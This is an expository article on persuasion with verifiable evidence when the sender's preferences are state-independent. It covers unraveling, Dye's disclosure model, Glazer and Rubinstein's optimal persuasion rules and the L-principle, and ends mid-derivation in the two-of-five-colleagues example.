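# Persuasion with hard evidence when the sender's preferences do not depend on the state

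## What does it mean to persuade with evidence when the sender always wants the same thing?

Persuasion with hard evidence is a topic in game theory and the economics of information. In its models, a sender knows facts that bear on a decision, and a receiver who does not know them makes the decision. The sender can show or withhold documents, test results or other proof, but he cannot forge them. Unlike much of the economics of communication, these models assume that the sender wants the same decision whatever the facts are.

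A job applicant wants the post whether or not he is fit for it. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2016) begins with a similar case, an employee who almost invariably answers "Of course" when asked whether he deserves a pay raise. Lawyers before a judge, sellers facing buyers and entrepreneurs facing investors are in much the same position. The receiver knows what such people want, but this doesn't help her tell who deserves it, because the deserving and the undeserving want it equally.

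### The parts of the model

Suppose a school needs a piano accompanist, and 40 of every 100 applicants can play. An applicant's *type* is everything he privately knows, including which evidence he holds. His preferences are *state-independent*, which means that his utility depends on the school's action and not on his type. If non-players didn't want the job, the school could ask applicants whether they play, and the non-players would admit that they don't. With state-independent preferences, non-players want the job as much as players do, so they have no such reason to admit it.

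A message that every type can send at no cost, such as "I play the piano well", is *cheap talk*. *Hard evidence* is a message that only some types can send, so receiving it rules the other types out. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, uses piano playing to show how economists model this. Each type t has a set M(t) of messages he can send. Someone who can play can either offer no proof or play a piece, which proves that he can. Someone who cannot play can only offer no proof. He cannot prove that he is unable to play, because a good pianist can also decline to play.

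Lipman then adds a time limit. Some applicants play classical music, some play blues and some play both, but the audition allows time for only one piece, so an applicant who plays both cannot show it. Economists call an evidence structure *normal* when every type can present all his evidence at once, so the time limit makes this one non-normal.

The receiver interprets messages by *Bayesian updating*. After she hears a message, the probability she gives to a type is that type's share of everyone who sends it. If all 40 players say "I play well" and 30 of the 60 non-players say it too, the chance that someone who says this can play is 40 in 70, or about 57 per cent.

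This calculation depends on which types of sender send which messages, and an equilibrium specifies this. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) defines a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* by three conditions. The receiver's beliefs follow from the sender's actual strategy by Bayes's rule. Her action after every message is the best one given those beliefs. Each type of sender chooses a message that serves him best, given how she will respond.

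The words "after every message" rule out some odd behaviour that is possible in a plain Nash equilibrium, which requires each side only to do its best against what the other side actually does. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who says nothing informative because the buyer has resolved to ignore him, and a buyer who loses nothing by ignoring him because he says nothing informative. But she would be foolish to ignore precise and relevant proof if he did produce it. Milgrom therefore uses *sequential equilibrium*, a stricter notion due to Kreps and Wilson. In his version, the buyer must form a conjecture after any report, even one she never expected. The conjecture must fit what the report proves, and she must act in her own interest given that conjecture.

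So far, the receiver has moved second and chosen her action freely. Under *receiver commitment*, she announces how she will respond to each message before the sender speaks, and she cannot change her mind afterwards. Hart and colleagues note that this power cannot hurt her, but whether it helps her depends on the setting. Under sender commitment, by contrast, the sender binds himself in advance to a way of releasing information.

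### Why words alone fail when the answer is yes or no

Suppose the school hires anyone who is more likely than not to play. At 57 per cent, it would hire everyone who claims to play well. The 30 non-players who kept quiet would then do better to make the claim too. But if all 100 applicants make it, the probability that a claimant can play falls back to 40 per cent, and the school hires nobody.

In general, each message has some probability of getting a yes. Every type of sender wants a yes and can send every message, so every type sends a message that is most likely to get it. All types therefore have the same probability of getting a yes.

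The receiver gains nothing from the messages, even if different types send different messages with equal chances of success. If she accepts for certain after every message in use, she is willing to accept after each one. Her prior belief is an average of her beliefs after the messages, so she would also have been willing to accept without hearing any. The same reasoning applies if she always rejects. If the probability that she accepts is strictly between zero and one, she must be indifferent between accepting and rejecting after each message, so the messages are again worth nothing to her. Similarly, when the receiver's action is an estimate of one number and the sender wants it high, every message in use must lead to the same estimate, because nobody would send a message that led to a lower one.

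The result does not hold for every decision. Lipnowski and Ravid give an example with three actions. A lawmaker can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or keep the status quo. One reform is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. She will pass a reform only if she is at least three-quarters sure that it is good. A think tank knows which one is good, but its payoff depends only on what she does: 2 for reform 2, 1 for reform 1 and 0 for the status quo.

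Honest advice would fail, because the think tank would always recommend reform 2. Suppose instead that it recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good, and also one time in three when it is bad. A recommendation of reform 2 then leaves the lawmaker three-quarters sure that it is good, which makes her indifferent, and she passes it half the time. This gives the think tank an expected payoff of 1. It also gets 1 from recommending reform 1, which the lawmaker passes for certain because the think tank recommends it only when it knows it is good. The think tank therefore has no reason to deviate, and the lawmaker learns something useful. The recommendation of reform 1 is credible because the recommendation of reform 2 has become less informative, so the think tank no longer gains by switching to it.

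The drawback of the lawmaker's coin toss is that a good reform sometimes isn't adopted. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) shows more generally that when the sender's payoff is state-independent, a cheap-talk outcome is efficient only if it delivers his favourite action with certainty.

Cheap talk can also be informative when the state has several dimensions. In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (2010), Chakraborty and Harbaugh give the example of a news network that knows how serious two political scandals are. The network wants its audience to think both are grave, but cares four times as much about the first. Each possible pair of seriousness levels is a point in a square. A line through the centre divides the square in two, and the network reports only which side the true point is on. If the network prefers one message at a given angle of the line, rotating the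 line by half a turn swaps the two messages and reverses the preference. At some angle in between, the network is indifferent and can therefore tell the truth. At that angle, playing up the first scandal raises the audience's estimate of it only a little, while playing up the second raises the estimate of the second much more, which offsets the network's weaker interest in it. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that such an equilibrium exists for any continuous state-independent utility and any prior with full support, provided there are at least two dimensions.

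Comparative claims can inform the receiver, but they depend on her knowing fairly precisely how the sender trades one thing off against another. According to *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023), Diehl and Kuzmics showed in 2021 that informative communication disappears from the Chakraborty–Harbaugh model once the receiver is uncertain about the sender's utility function. Chakraborty and Harbaugh had found that it survives milder uncertainty, for example when the sender's preferences can take only a few forms and he has information on a larger number of dimensions.

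### What evidence adds, and how silence unravels

Persuasion with evidence does not require this balancing. In most models of communication, types behave differently because their incentives differ. In the classic account of education as a signal, talented workers take more schooling because they find it easier. In standard cheap-talk models, different types want different actions. Hart and colleagues point out that neither difference exists in their setting, where types behave differently because they have different messages available. The school left the post empty when applicants could only talk. If it instead hires whoever sits down and plays, the 40 players play and get the job. The other 60 want the job just as much, but they cannot play.

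Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom in the same year found that all the evidence comes out when the facts are a matter of degree. For example, an employer sets a wage as close as she can to what a worker is worth. His worth is the *value* of his type, meaning the action she would choose if she knew the type. Her loss is the square of her error, so after any message her best wage is the average value of the workers who send it. Equal numbers of workers are worth $10, $20 and $30 an hour. Each can prove his worth, and each wants the highest wage he can get.

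Suppose everyone keeps quiet. The employer pays the average, $20. A $30 worker does better by showing his proof, so he shows it. Those who remain silent are now worth $15 on average, so a $20 worker also does better by showing his proof. Anyone still silent must then be a $10 worker, who earns $10 whether he speaks or not. These are steps in reasoning and need not happen in sequence. Economists call the argument *unraveling*.

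Grossman's example is a seller of boxes that hold from zero to 100 apples. If the seller promises on the label that a box holds at least six, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. This is the most extreme form of *skepticism*, in which the receiver assumes the worst that the evidence allows. The seller can then do no better than to disclose everything.

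Milgrom gives a different proof that needs no chain of steps. No worker can earn less than his value, since he could always prove it. Each wage equals the average value of the workers who receive it, so wages and values have the same overall average. Since nobody earns less than his value and the averages are equal, nobody can earn more. The proofs workers show may differ between equilibria, as Lipman remarks, but each worker's wage is the same in all of them.

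Grossman asked whether the law should require sellers to disclose what they know. His result implies that such a law adds nothing to a law against lying when buyers can check claims at no cost after the sale. He limits the result to claims of this kind, which include the weight of a diamond but not a doctor's claim to be the best in the world.

The argument also requires that the sender gain from every improvement in the receiver's opinion, which can fail when the receiver makes a yes-or-no decision. Lipman considers an employer who cannot adjust the wage and can only hire or reject. If the wage is fixed at $15, there is one equilibrium in which every worker proves his worth and the employer hires the $20 and $30 workers. In another, nobody proves anything and she hires them all, because the average worker is worth $20. The $30 worker could raise her opinion of him, but he would gain nothing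 because he already has the job. Vague proof is also possible in equilibrium. At a fixed wage of $24, she would hire nobody if all the workers stayed silent. But if a reference can certify "worth at least $20", the $20 and $30 workers can both present it and prove nothing more. They are worth $25 on average, so she hires both, although she would reject the $20 workers if she could tell them apart. With only two actions, then, perfect evidence does not guarantee full disclosure, and how well the receiver does can depend on which equilibrium the parties play.

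### When the sender may have nothing to show

Unraveling also requires the receiver to know that the proof exists. Milgrom recognized this. His model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested a model in which the buyer could not do this, but did not explore it.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, an accounting paper, Dye (1985) wanted to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. In the model that now carries his name, the sender has conclusive evidence with some probability and otherwise has none. The receiver cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or knows nothing.

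In the example with three kinds of worker, suppose there are 20 of each kind and half of each can prove their value. If all 60 stay silent, the employer pays each of them the average, $20. The ten who can prove they are worth $30 therefore come forward, which lowers the average among the other 50 to $18. The ten who can prove they are worth $20 then come forward too, and the average among the remaining 40 falls to $17.50. The process stops there, because the ten who can prove they are worth $10 do better by staying silent. The employer cannot tell them from workers without proof, so they are paid $7.50 more than their value. This comes at the expense of the workers who are worth $30 but cannot prove it, who each get $12.50 less than their value.

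In general, write v for a type's value and v\* for what the receiver pays for silence. Equilibrium requires

v\* = E[v | the sender has no evidence, or v ≤ v\*].

The value of staying silent is therefore also the cutoff below which the sender hides his evidence, and exactly one number satisfies the equation. Senders with evidence above the cutoff show it, while those with evidence below it stay silent, so the receiver cannot tell them apart from senders who have none.

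The receiver is still skeptical of silence, but only partly. A silent worker earns $2.50 less than the average of $20, whereas under full unraveling he would earn $10 less. The receiver becomes more skeptical as she grows more confident that the worker has proof. If nine workers in ten had papers, a silent worker would earn $12.50. As that proportion approaches one, his wage approaches $10, as under full unraveling.

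*Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) studies the same uncertainty and shows how a manager can be found to have withheld information. Suppose investors learn bad news about the firm from another source. They lower their estimate of the firm's value if it stays silent, and a manager who withheld poor figures may now find that they are better than investors expect. If he publishes them at that point, he reveals that he had them all along.

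Share prices show some signs of this behaviour. Dekel (2016), in *On Evidence in Games and Mechanism Design*, explains that Shin used the Dye model in 2003 to compare firms that choose what to disclose with firms that must disclose whatever they know. When disclosure is compulsory, the lowest price follows a proven failure, which leaves no uncertainty. When disclosure is voluntary, the low price follows silence, and much uncertainty remains. Dekel describes the data as broadly consistent with the voluntary case, since lower prices come before greater uncertainty. This support is indirect because nobody observes the withheld evidence itself.

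Dye's sender has either complete proof or none. Real applicants and litigants hold a mix of favorable and unfavorable evidence, and they may have time to show only part of it, or face a receiver who can check only part of it. One of the two questions that the later models address is what each type of sender discloses in these cases and what the receiver should infer about the evidence not shown.

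The other concerns receiver commitment. The employer above pays $17.50 to an applicant who stays silent because that is her best response to silence, though she knows she is overpaying some people who could have shown her the truth. Could she do better by publishing a binding wage schedule before anyone applies? Glazer and Rubinstein first studied this kind of question in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) and *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (2006), for a receiver who can only accept or refuse. They looked for her best *persuasion rule*, a function that gives the probability of acceptance after each possible message, and compared it with what she would do without commitment. Hart and colleagues asked the same question about a receiver who, like the employer, chooses a reward on a scale.

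## How should a receiver decide when she can check only one fact?

An employer wants to hire a worker only if he did well enough, on average, in his last two jobs. He tells her about both, but she has time to interview only one of his former employers. His account is cheap talk, while the interview supplies hard evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein open their 2004 paper with this case and ask what rule the employer should commit to before the worker speaks if she wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible.

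### The model

The sender's type is a pair of values (x₁, x₂), which Glazer and Rubinstein call *aspects*. The receiver wants to accept some types and reject the rest, but she knows only how likely each type is. After the sender speaks, the receiver can learn the exact value of at most one aspect before she accepts or rejects.

A *mechanism* consists of a set of messages and the receiver's plan for responding to each one. The plan specifies the probabilities that she checks aspect 1, aspect 2 or nothing, and what she will decide after each possible finding. The sender knows the mechanism and picks the message that gives his type the best chance of acceptance.

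The error probability μ for a type is the chance that the receiver rejects him if he is deserving, or accepts him if he is undeserving. The mechanism's error probability is the average of μ over all types, weighted by how likely they are, and an optimal mechanism minimizes this average. Both kinds of mistake count equally here, but the results still hold if some mistakes are worse than others.

In the simplest mechanisms, the sender's message determines which aspect the receiver checks. Such a fixed rule amounts to two lists of persuasive facts, one for each aspect, and she accepts anyone who can show a fact on either list. For example, the employer might ask for one reference of a certain standard from either job. Alternatively, she can ask the worker to report on both jobs, toss a coin to decide which former employer to interview, and hire him if the interview confirms his report. Glazer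 and Rubinstein call this the *fair random mechanism*.

### The L-principle

Suppose a worker did either well or badly in each of two jobs, and the employer wants to hire only workers who did well in both. If she hires such a worker after checking his first job, she would also hire someone who made the same claims but did well only in that job. If she checks the second job instead, someone who did well only in the second could be hired. She can avoid both mistakes by rejecting the worker who did well in both jobs, but that would also be a mistake.

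The *L-principle* makes this exact. Let (i, j) be a deserving type, and let (i, s) and (t, j) be undeserving types that each share one aspect with him. Then in every mechanism

μ(i, j) + μ(i, s) + μ(t, j) ≥ 1.

On a grid of types, the three form the corner and the two ends of a letter L.

To prove it, let m be the best message for (i, j), and suppose all three types send it. Consider any outcome of the receiver's randomization after she hears m. If she rejects (i, j), she makes a mistake about him. If she accepts him after finding that aspect 1 equals i, she also accepts (i, s). If she accepts him after finding that aspect 2 equals j, she also accepts (t, j). If she accepts him without checking, she accepts both. Every outcome therefore brings at least one mistake about the three types, so the probabilities of the three mistakes add up to at least 1. The undeserving types may have better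 messages than m, but using those only raises the probability that she wrongly accepts them.

The principle holds whatever the probabilities of the types are, and it gives a way to prove that a mechanism is optimal. If the types are equally likely and contain five non-overlapping L's, every mechanism has at least five errors in total, so a mechanism with exactly five is optimal.

### When one high value should be enough

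Now suppose each aspect is a number between 0 and 1, all pairs are equally likely, and the receiver should accept when the two values sum to at least 1. The types fill a square of area 1, and a diagonal separates the half she should accept from the half she should reject.

If the receiver ignores what the sender says, she can do no better than to check one aspect, such as the first, and accept if it is at least 1/2. She then wrongly accepts types such as (0.7, 0.1) and wrongly rejects types such as (0.3, 0.9). Each group fills a triangle of area 1/8, so she errs with probability 1/4.

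Suppose instead that she asks him to point to an aspect worth at least z, where z is 1/2 or more, and checks that one. She now rejects deserving types whose values are both below z. They fill a triangle of area (2z − 1)²/2. She accepts undeserving types with one value of at least z, who fill two triangles of area (1 − z)²/2 each. The total error is

(2z − 1)²/2 + (1 − z)².

At z = 1/2 the error is still 1/4, so the receiver gains nothing by letting the sender choose. The error is smallest at z = 2/3, where it is 1/18 + 2/18 = 1/6.

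The bar has to be higher than 1/2 because the sender picks the aspect. If the receiver picked it and found exactly 1/2, the other value would be equally likely to fall on either side of 1/2, so accepting would be right half the time. If the bar is z and a sender shows exactly z because his other aspect falls below it, that other value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and z. He deserves acceptance only if it is at least 1 − z. Accepting him is right half the time when 1 − z is half of z, which gives z = 2/3.

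Glazer and Rubinstein use the L-principle to show that no other mechanism can do better. Take the deserving types whose values are both at most 2/3, which fill a triangle of area 1/18. Subtracting 1/3 from either value of such a type gives an undeserving type and leaves the other value unchanged. The deserving type and the two undeserving types obtained this way form an L. As the deserving type varies over its triangle, these L's cover three triangles without overlapping, so the errors in those triangles total at least 1/18.

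A similar family of L's starts from the undeserving types whose first value is above 2/3. Adding 1/3 to such a type's second value gives a deserving type, and subtracting 2/3 from the deserving type's first value gives another undeserving type. This family adds at least 1/18 to the error probability, and so does its mirror image. The three families do not overlap, so every mechanism has an error probability of at least 3/18, or 1/6.

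Tossing a coin to choose which aspect to check would raise the error probability back to 1/4. Under this fair random mechanism, any undeserving sender can tell the truth about one aspect and claim a perfect 1 for the other, which gets him accepted half the time.

### When no single fact is good news

A suspect's lawyer argues that two witnesses contradict each other. The judge wants to release the suspect only if they do, but she can investigate just one of them. Suppose each testimony is 1, 2 or 3, and all nine pairs are equally likely. The witnesses conflict in six pairs and agree in three. If the judge learns only that the first witness said 2, the chance of a conflict is still two in three, as it would be if he had said 1 or 3.

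Suppose she uses the fair random mechanism. The lawyer states what both witnesses said, and she tosses a coin to decide which one to investigate. If the witnesses conflict, he tells the truth and his client goes free. If both said 2, he can claim that they said 2 and 3, but she catches him half the time. Each of the three agreeing pairs therefore has an error probability of 1/2. That gives 1.5 expected errors across the nine types, or an overall error probability of 1/6.

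The L-principle again rules out anything better. The conflicting pair (1, 3) forms an L with (1, 1) and (3, 3); (1, 2) forms one with (1, 1) and (2, 2); and (2, 3) forms one with (2, 2) and (3, 3). Adding the three inequalities shows that the errors for these conflicting pairs, plus twice the errors for the agreeing pairs, come to at least 3. Twice the total number of errors is at least as large as this sum, so the total is at least 1.5.

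Under a fixed rule, the judge either always or never releases a suspect of a given type, so the number of errors is a whole number and must be at least 2. She can achieve 2 by releasing the suspect whenever the lawyer shows a testimony other than 1. The lawyer can do this for every conflicting pair, but also for (2, 2) and (3, 3), which are the two errors. With I possible values, the best fixed rule gives I − 1 errors and the fair random mechanism gives I/2, so the difference grows with I.

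### Why a random check makes an unverified claim useful

Under the fixed rule, the lawyer knows the judge will not check the other testimony, so he can say what he likes about it and she can ignore what he says. *Persuasion and dynamic communication* (Sher, 2014) describes the same problem in a job interview, where a candidate who can predict the follow-up questions may lie about everything else.

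The coin toss forces the lawyer to name both values before he knows which one the judge will investigate. She sees no more evidence than before, but when the testimony she investigates matches his claim, she has some reason to believe the rest of it, because a false claim would have passed the check only half the time. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) describe randomization as a verification device that lets the receiver get more information from the sender than she eventually verifies.

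How much she can learn this way depends on what the sender gains from her opinion. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, keep the same square of types and single check but drop the yes-or-no decision. A firm can test a programmer's math or his coding, and he wants its estimate of the sum of his two skills to be as high as possible. The firm lets him choose the probability of a math test, and in equilibrium he sets it equal to math's share of his total skill. A programmer with 0.6 in math and 0.2 in coding therefore chooses a math test with probability 3/4. The firm infers from this choice that his math is three times his coding, so testing either skill reveals both. If it tests his math and finds 0.6, for example, it infers that his coding is 0.2.

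He could pretend to be equally good at both by asking for even odds of each test. The firm would then estimate his total at 1.2 after a math test and 0.4 after a coding test. These average to his true total of 0.8, so the lie gains him nothing. But if the firm's only decision were whether to hire him, and it hired everyone with a total of at least 1, the same lie would get him the job half the time instead of never. This is why Carroll and Egorov's firm can learn the whole truth, while the receiver in Glazer and Rubinstein's square must accept an error probability of 1/6.

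### Finding the best mechanism

In these examples, the proofs depend on spotting the right L's. Glazer and Rubinstein replace this with a general method for any problem with finitely many types. Write p(x) for the probability of type x, and treat his error probability as an unknown κ(x). Then

minimize the sum of p(x)κ(x) over all types x,

subject to κ(i, j) + κ(i, s) + κ(t, j) ≥ 1 for every L, and κ(x) ≥ 0 for every x.

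This is a *linear program*, meaning that its objective and constraints are linear. By the L-principle, every mechanism's errors satisfy the constraints, so no mechanism can have a lower error probability than the program's minimum.

It is less obvious that some mechanism achieves the minimum, because not every set of numbers that satisfies the constraints corresponds to a mechanism. Suppose (i, j), (i, s) and (t, j) all deserve acceptance. The constraints allow the receiver always to accept (i, j) and never to accept the other two. But in any actual mechanism, the sender in at least one of those two states could send the same message as in (i, j) and have some chance of being accepted.

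Glazer and Rubinstein build a mechanism from the solution to show that this problem does not arise at the minimum. The sender reports his type, and the receiver rejects him if he admits to being undeserving. If he claims to be a deserving type (i, j), she rejects him outright with probability κ(i, j). Otherwise she checks one aspect and accepts him if it is as he claimed. She checks aspect 1 with a probability no greater than the smallest κ among undeserving types whose first value is i, and aspect 2 with a probability no greater than the smallest κ among undeserving types whose second value is j. At the minimum, the three probabilities can always be made to add up to 1.

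An undeserving type (i, s) who claims to be (i, j) is accepted only if the receiver verifies aspect 1, which happens with probability at most κ(i, s). A deserving type who tells the truth is rejected only if the receiver rejects outright, which happens with probability κ(i, j). The errors are therefore no larger than in the solution to the program, and since no mechanism can improve on that solution, they must equal the errors in it. The program also has a dual, a companion problem that yields a strategy for the sender and matters when the receiver cannot commit.

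### A fair coin is enough

The receiver never needs more than a fair coin to randomize in such a mechanism. A linear program like this one always has a solution at an extreme point, a corner of the set that the constraints allow. Glazer and Rubinstein conjectured that at every corner the error probabilities are 0 or 1 for deserving types and 0, 1/2 or 1 for undeserving ones. The mathematician Noga Alon found a counterexample on a four-by-four grid, but proved in *Problems and results in Extremal Combinatorics-II* that at every corner each error probability is 0, 1/2 or 1 for both deserving and undeserving types.

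The proof reduces the equations that determine a corner to ones with at most two unknowns each, all with coefficients of 1 or −1. We can solve these by substituting from one equation into the next until we reach an unknown whose value is already a whole number or return to the unknown where we began. In the second case, we get at worst an equation that sets twice the unknown equal to a whole number, so halves are the only fractions that can appear.

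When a sender claims to deserve acceptance, then, the receiver needs only four responses. She can reject him, verify one particular aspect, toss a coin to choose which aspect to verify, or toss a coin to choose between rejecting him and verifying one particular aspect. The last response can be necessary, even though it means she sometimes rejects a claim without checking it. Glazer and Rubinstein give an example with 56 equally likely types in which every optimal mechanism rejects at least one deserving type with probability 1/2.

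The fair random mechanism also limits how badly the receiver can do. Suppose a share δ of senders deserve acceptance. If she rejects everyone, her error probability is δ. If she uses the fair random mechanism, she accepts every deserving sender and accepts an undeserving one at most half the time, because he must lie about at least one aspect, so her error probability is at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of the two error probabilities is at most 1/3 for any δ.

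The judge can sometimes reach this limit. Suppose she should release the suspect only if the two witnesses agree. If each witness can give one of three testimonies, three of the nine types deserve release. Rejecting everyone gives three errors. The fair random mechanism also gives three on average, since it releases each of the six undeserving types half the time. The nine types divide into three L's that do not overlap, so she cannot do better than three errors, or an error probability of 1/3.

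These mechanisms are optimal only for the receiver. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, each aspect runs from 1 to 5 and the receiver should accept when the sum is 6, 8 or 10. She makes eight errors in 25 types whether she uses the fair random mechanism or accepts anyone who can show a 5. But the sender gets a yes 68 per cent of the time under the first and only 36 per cent under the second.

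### When no coin is needed

Glazer and Rubinstein's Proposition 5 gives conditions under which a fixed rule is optimal. The types must be spread evenly over the unit square, and raising either value must never turn a deserving type into an undeserving one. The undeserving types must also form a closed, convex set, so a straight line between any two of them passes only through undeserving types. Under these conditions, it is optimal for the receiver to set a bar for each aspect and accept anyone who clears at least one. The proof generalizes the triangles used above. The conditions fit decisions in which strength in one aspect can make up for weakness in the other, such as when the average matters.

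They do not fit a job that requires a minimum in both. In Example 8 of the same paper, each aspect again runs from 1 to 5, and all 25 types are equally likely. A sender is undeserving if either value is 1 or both are 2. Higher values are still always better, but the undeserving types now run along two sides of the grid, and a line from (1, 5) to (5, 1) passes through deserving types. The fair random mechanism gives 4.5 errors, because the type (1, 1) shares no value with any deserving type and never gets through, while each of the other nine undeserving types succeeds half the time. The L-principle shows that 4.5 is the minimum. A fixed rule gives a whole number of errors, so it must give at least five. The receiver can achieve five by accepting anyone whose first value is 2 or more.

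Even when the aspects can make up for one another, randomizing may help if there are more than two of them. Suppose three aspects are each good or bad, all eight combinations are equally likely, and the receiver should accept when at least two are good. In Glazer and Rubinstein's optimal mechanism, the sender names two aspects, and the receiver checks one of them at random and accepts if it is good. She makes mistakes only on the three combinations with a single good aspect, each of which she wrongly accepts half the time, so the expected number of errors across the eight combinations is 1.5, compared with at least two under any rule that doesn't randomize.

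Ball and Gao (2025) find the same behavior in *Checking Cheap Talk*, in a market where the buyer makes no commitments. A seller names the two best of a product's three attributes, and the buyer checks one of these two at random and buys if it is good. This is an equilibrium as long as the price is high enough that she does not buy after a bad result, and low enough that she prefers checking a recommended attribute to checking the other one. If each attribute is good half the time and adds $1 to the product's value to her, their conditions hold at any price from $0.60 to about $1.67.

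With three aspects and one check, the L-principle still holds but may not be enough to find the best mechanism. In Sher's example, each aspect is 0 or 1, and the receiver should accept if the number of 1s is even. Any undeserving sender can claim to be deserving by lying about one aspect. If the receiver checks one aspect at random, she catches him only a third of the time, and her error probability is 1/3. Sher shows that this is optimal, although the L-principle alone would allow 1/4. Under the principle, each possible check leads to at least one mistake, but here each check lets through two of the three undeserving types that differ from a deserving type in one aspect.

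Sher therefore uses a larger linear program, which directly requires that an undeserving type's chance of acceptance be at least as high as he could get from any false claim. The time a computer needs to solve it grows only moderately with the size of the problem. The receiver's calculation is harder if she cannot randomize her checks, because finding the best rule is then *NP-hard* in general, which means that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

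A receiver who uses a fixed rule does not need to ask for a claim. She can publish her lists of persuasive facts and let the sender show whichever one he has. This makes the problem a special case of Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 model, in which the sender picks the evidence.

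## Which facts should persuade when the sender picks what to show?

A manager wants to approve a project only if at least three of five colleagues, Alice, Beth, Christina, Dan and Edward, favor it. The project's sponsor knows what all five think and wants it approved whatever they think. He has time to bring only two of them to the manager's office, and he chooses which two. She has to decide which pairs should persuade her. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) study this kind of problem.

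### The model

Each type x has a set σ(x) of statements, and the sender makes exactly one statement from his set. Showing two documents together counts as one statement, so a sender with enough time can show both. Limits on the sender's time or the receiver's attention remove statements from σ(x). The sponsor's set contains every group of at most two colleagues who favor the project, including the empty group, which means silence.

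In the single-check model, the sender could always show the value of an aspect, whether good or bad. The 2006 model also covers one-sided evidence, like the piano audition, which could prove that an applicant plays but not that he doesn't.

A persuasion rule f gives an acceptance probability f(s) for each statement s, and the sender makes the statement available to him that is most likely to be accepted. As before, μ(x) is the error probability for type x, and the best rule minimizes the average of μ(x) over all types.

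### Persuasion and the rules of conversation

Glazer and Rubinstein's interest in these rules came from *pragmatics*, the branch of linguistics that studies how people find meaning beyond a statement's literal content. The philosopher Paul Grice held that listeners in ordinary conversation rely on a *cooperative principle*, which lets them assume that the speaker shares their interests. In Glazer and Rubinstein's example, someone who knows how all ten voters in an election will vote tells you that three of them support candidate A. In a friendly conversation, you would take the three as typical and expect A to win. But if the speaker wants you to believe this whatever the truth is, the same statement is weak evidence, because he may have picked out A's only three supporters.

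Instead of the cooperative principle, they imagine a designer who sets the rules of persuasion before anyone speaks. The designer wants the listener to be right as often as possible, given that the speaker is self-interested and can present only a limited amount. They do this to compare the rules such a designer would choose with the rules people actually follow, which nobody need have designed.

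Glazer and Rubinstein began this research programme with *Debates and Decisions* (2001), which concerns two informed parties who want opposite decisions. They asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine a debate about which of two television channels is better. An expert has reported on each weekday separately, and the opponent quotes Tuesday's report. The student can reply with Wednesday's report or Thursday's, both of which favor his side. Of 58 students, about 69 per cent chose Wednesday's, although Wednesday is no more important than Thursday. Another 62 students were asked to reply to an opponent who cited falling standards of education in Amsterdam, and 78 per cent chose evidence from Brussels over evidence from Manila, Cairo or Mexico City.

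Glazer and Rubinstein report a later survey in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, in which the opponent praises the musician on the far left of a band. About 66 per cent of students preferred to reply that the musician second from the left was terrible, rather than that the musician fourth from the left was. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that the listener would take a reply about the fourth musician as an admission that the musicians in between were good.

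These surveys show which arguments students expected to work, not whether listeners found them convincing. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, studied listeners directly. In their model, weak evidence for a claim can lower a listener's belief in it, but only if she expects the speaker to try to persuade her and to prefer his strongest evidence. The model fitted their experimental results better than the alternatives they tested.

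### Choosing two colleagues out of five

If the sponsor had time to bring three colleagues, the manager could insist on three supporters and never make a mistake. With only two, she can't avoid some errors. Suppose each colleague is equally likely to be for or against, independently of the others, so all 32 combinations of opinions are equally likely.

If any two supporters persuade her, she wrongly approves the project in the ten combinations with exactly two supporters. Her error probability is 10/32.

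She can do better by rejecting some pairs. Suppose she lists the colleagues in alphabetical order and accepts only neighbors on the list, such as Beth and Christina. There are four neighboring pairs, and she wrongly approves the project when one of them are its only supporters. She also wrongly rejects it when the supporters are Alice, Christina and Edward, because no two of them are neighbors. That gives five mistakes, or an error probability of 5/32.

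The best rule is to accept two women or two men, but not one of each. Any three supporters include at least two of the same sex, so a deserving sponsor always succeeds. An undeserving one succeeds only when his two supporters are of the same sex. There are three such pairs of women and one of men, so the error probability falls to 4/32.

The colleagues' sex, which has no bearing on how good their judgment is, matters only because the sponsor knows the rule. If he brings Alice and Dan, the manager can infer that he found no second woman and no second man in favor, so the project has just two supporters. Any other division into groups of three and two would work as well, though Glazer and Rubinstein note that the rule is most attractive when the division is prominent. Sher points out that every optimal rule in this example treats some equally informative facts differently. If the manager insisted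 on treating all five colleagues alike, the best she could do would be to accept any two supporters, making ten mistakes instead of four.

The same thing happens in another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples. Three numbers are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the receiver should accept if at least two of them exceed 1/2. The sender can reveal only one. If any number above 1/2 persuades her, she errs with probability 3/8. Her best rule is to accept only when he shows that the first number exceeds 1/2, which reduces the error probability to 1/4. Under this rule, a first number of 0.9 is no more persuasive than one of 0.6, and a high second number does not persuade her.

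### Why the manager cannot make fewer than four mistakes

The L-principle from the single-check model extends to any kind of evidence. An L now consists of a deserving type x and a set T of undeserving types, such that at least one type in T can make each statement that x can make. For every persuasion rule,

μ(x) + the sum of μ(t) over all t in T ≥ 1.

To see why, let s be the best statement for x, so that μ(x) = 1 − f(s). Some undeserving type t in T can also make s, so the receiver accepts t with probability at least f(s). The errors for x and t alone therefore add up to at least 1.

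Suppose Alice, Beth and Christina are the project's only supporters. Whatever the sponsor can show, he could also show it in at least one of the three cases where just two of these women support the project. These four types form an L, so their errors add up to at least 1. There are ten possible trios of supporters and each gives an inequality of this kind. Let a be the total error over the ten types with exactly three supporters, and b the total over the ten types with exactly two. Each pair belongs to three trios, so adding the ten inequalities gives

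a + 3b ≥ 10.

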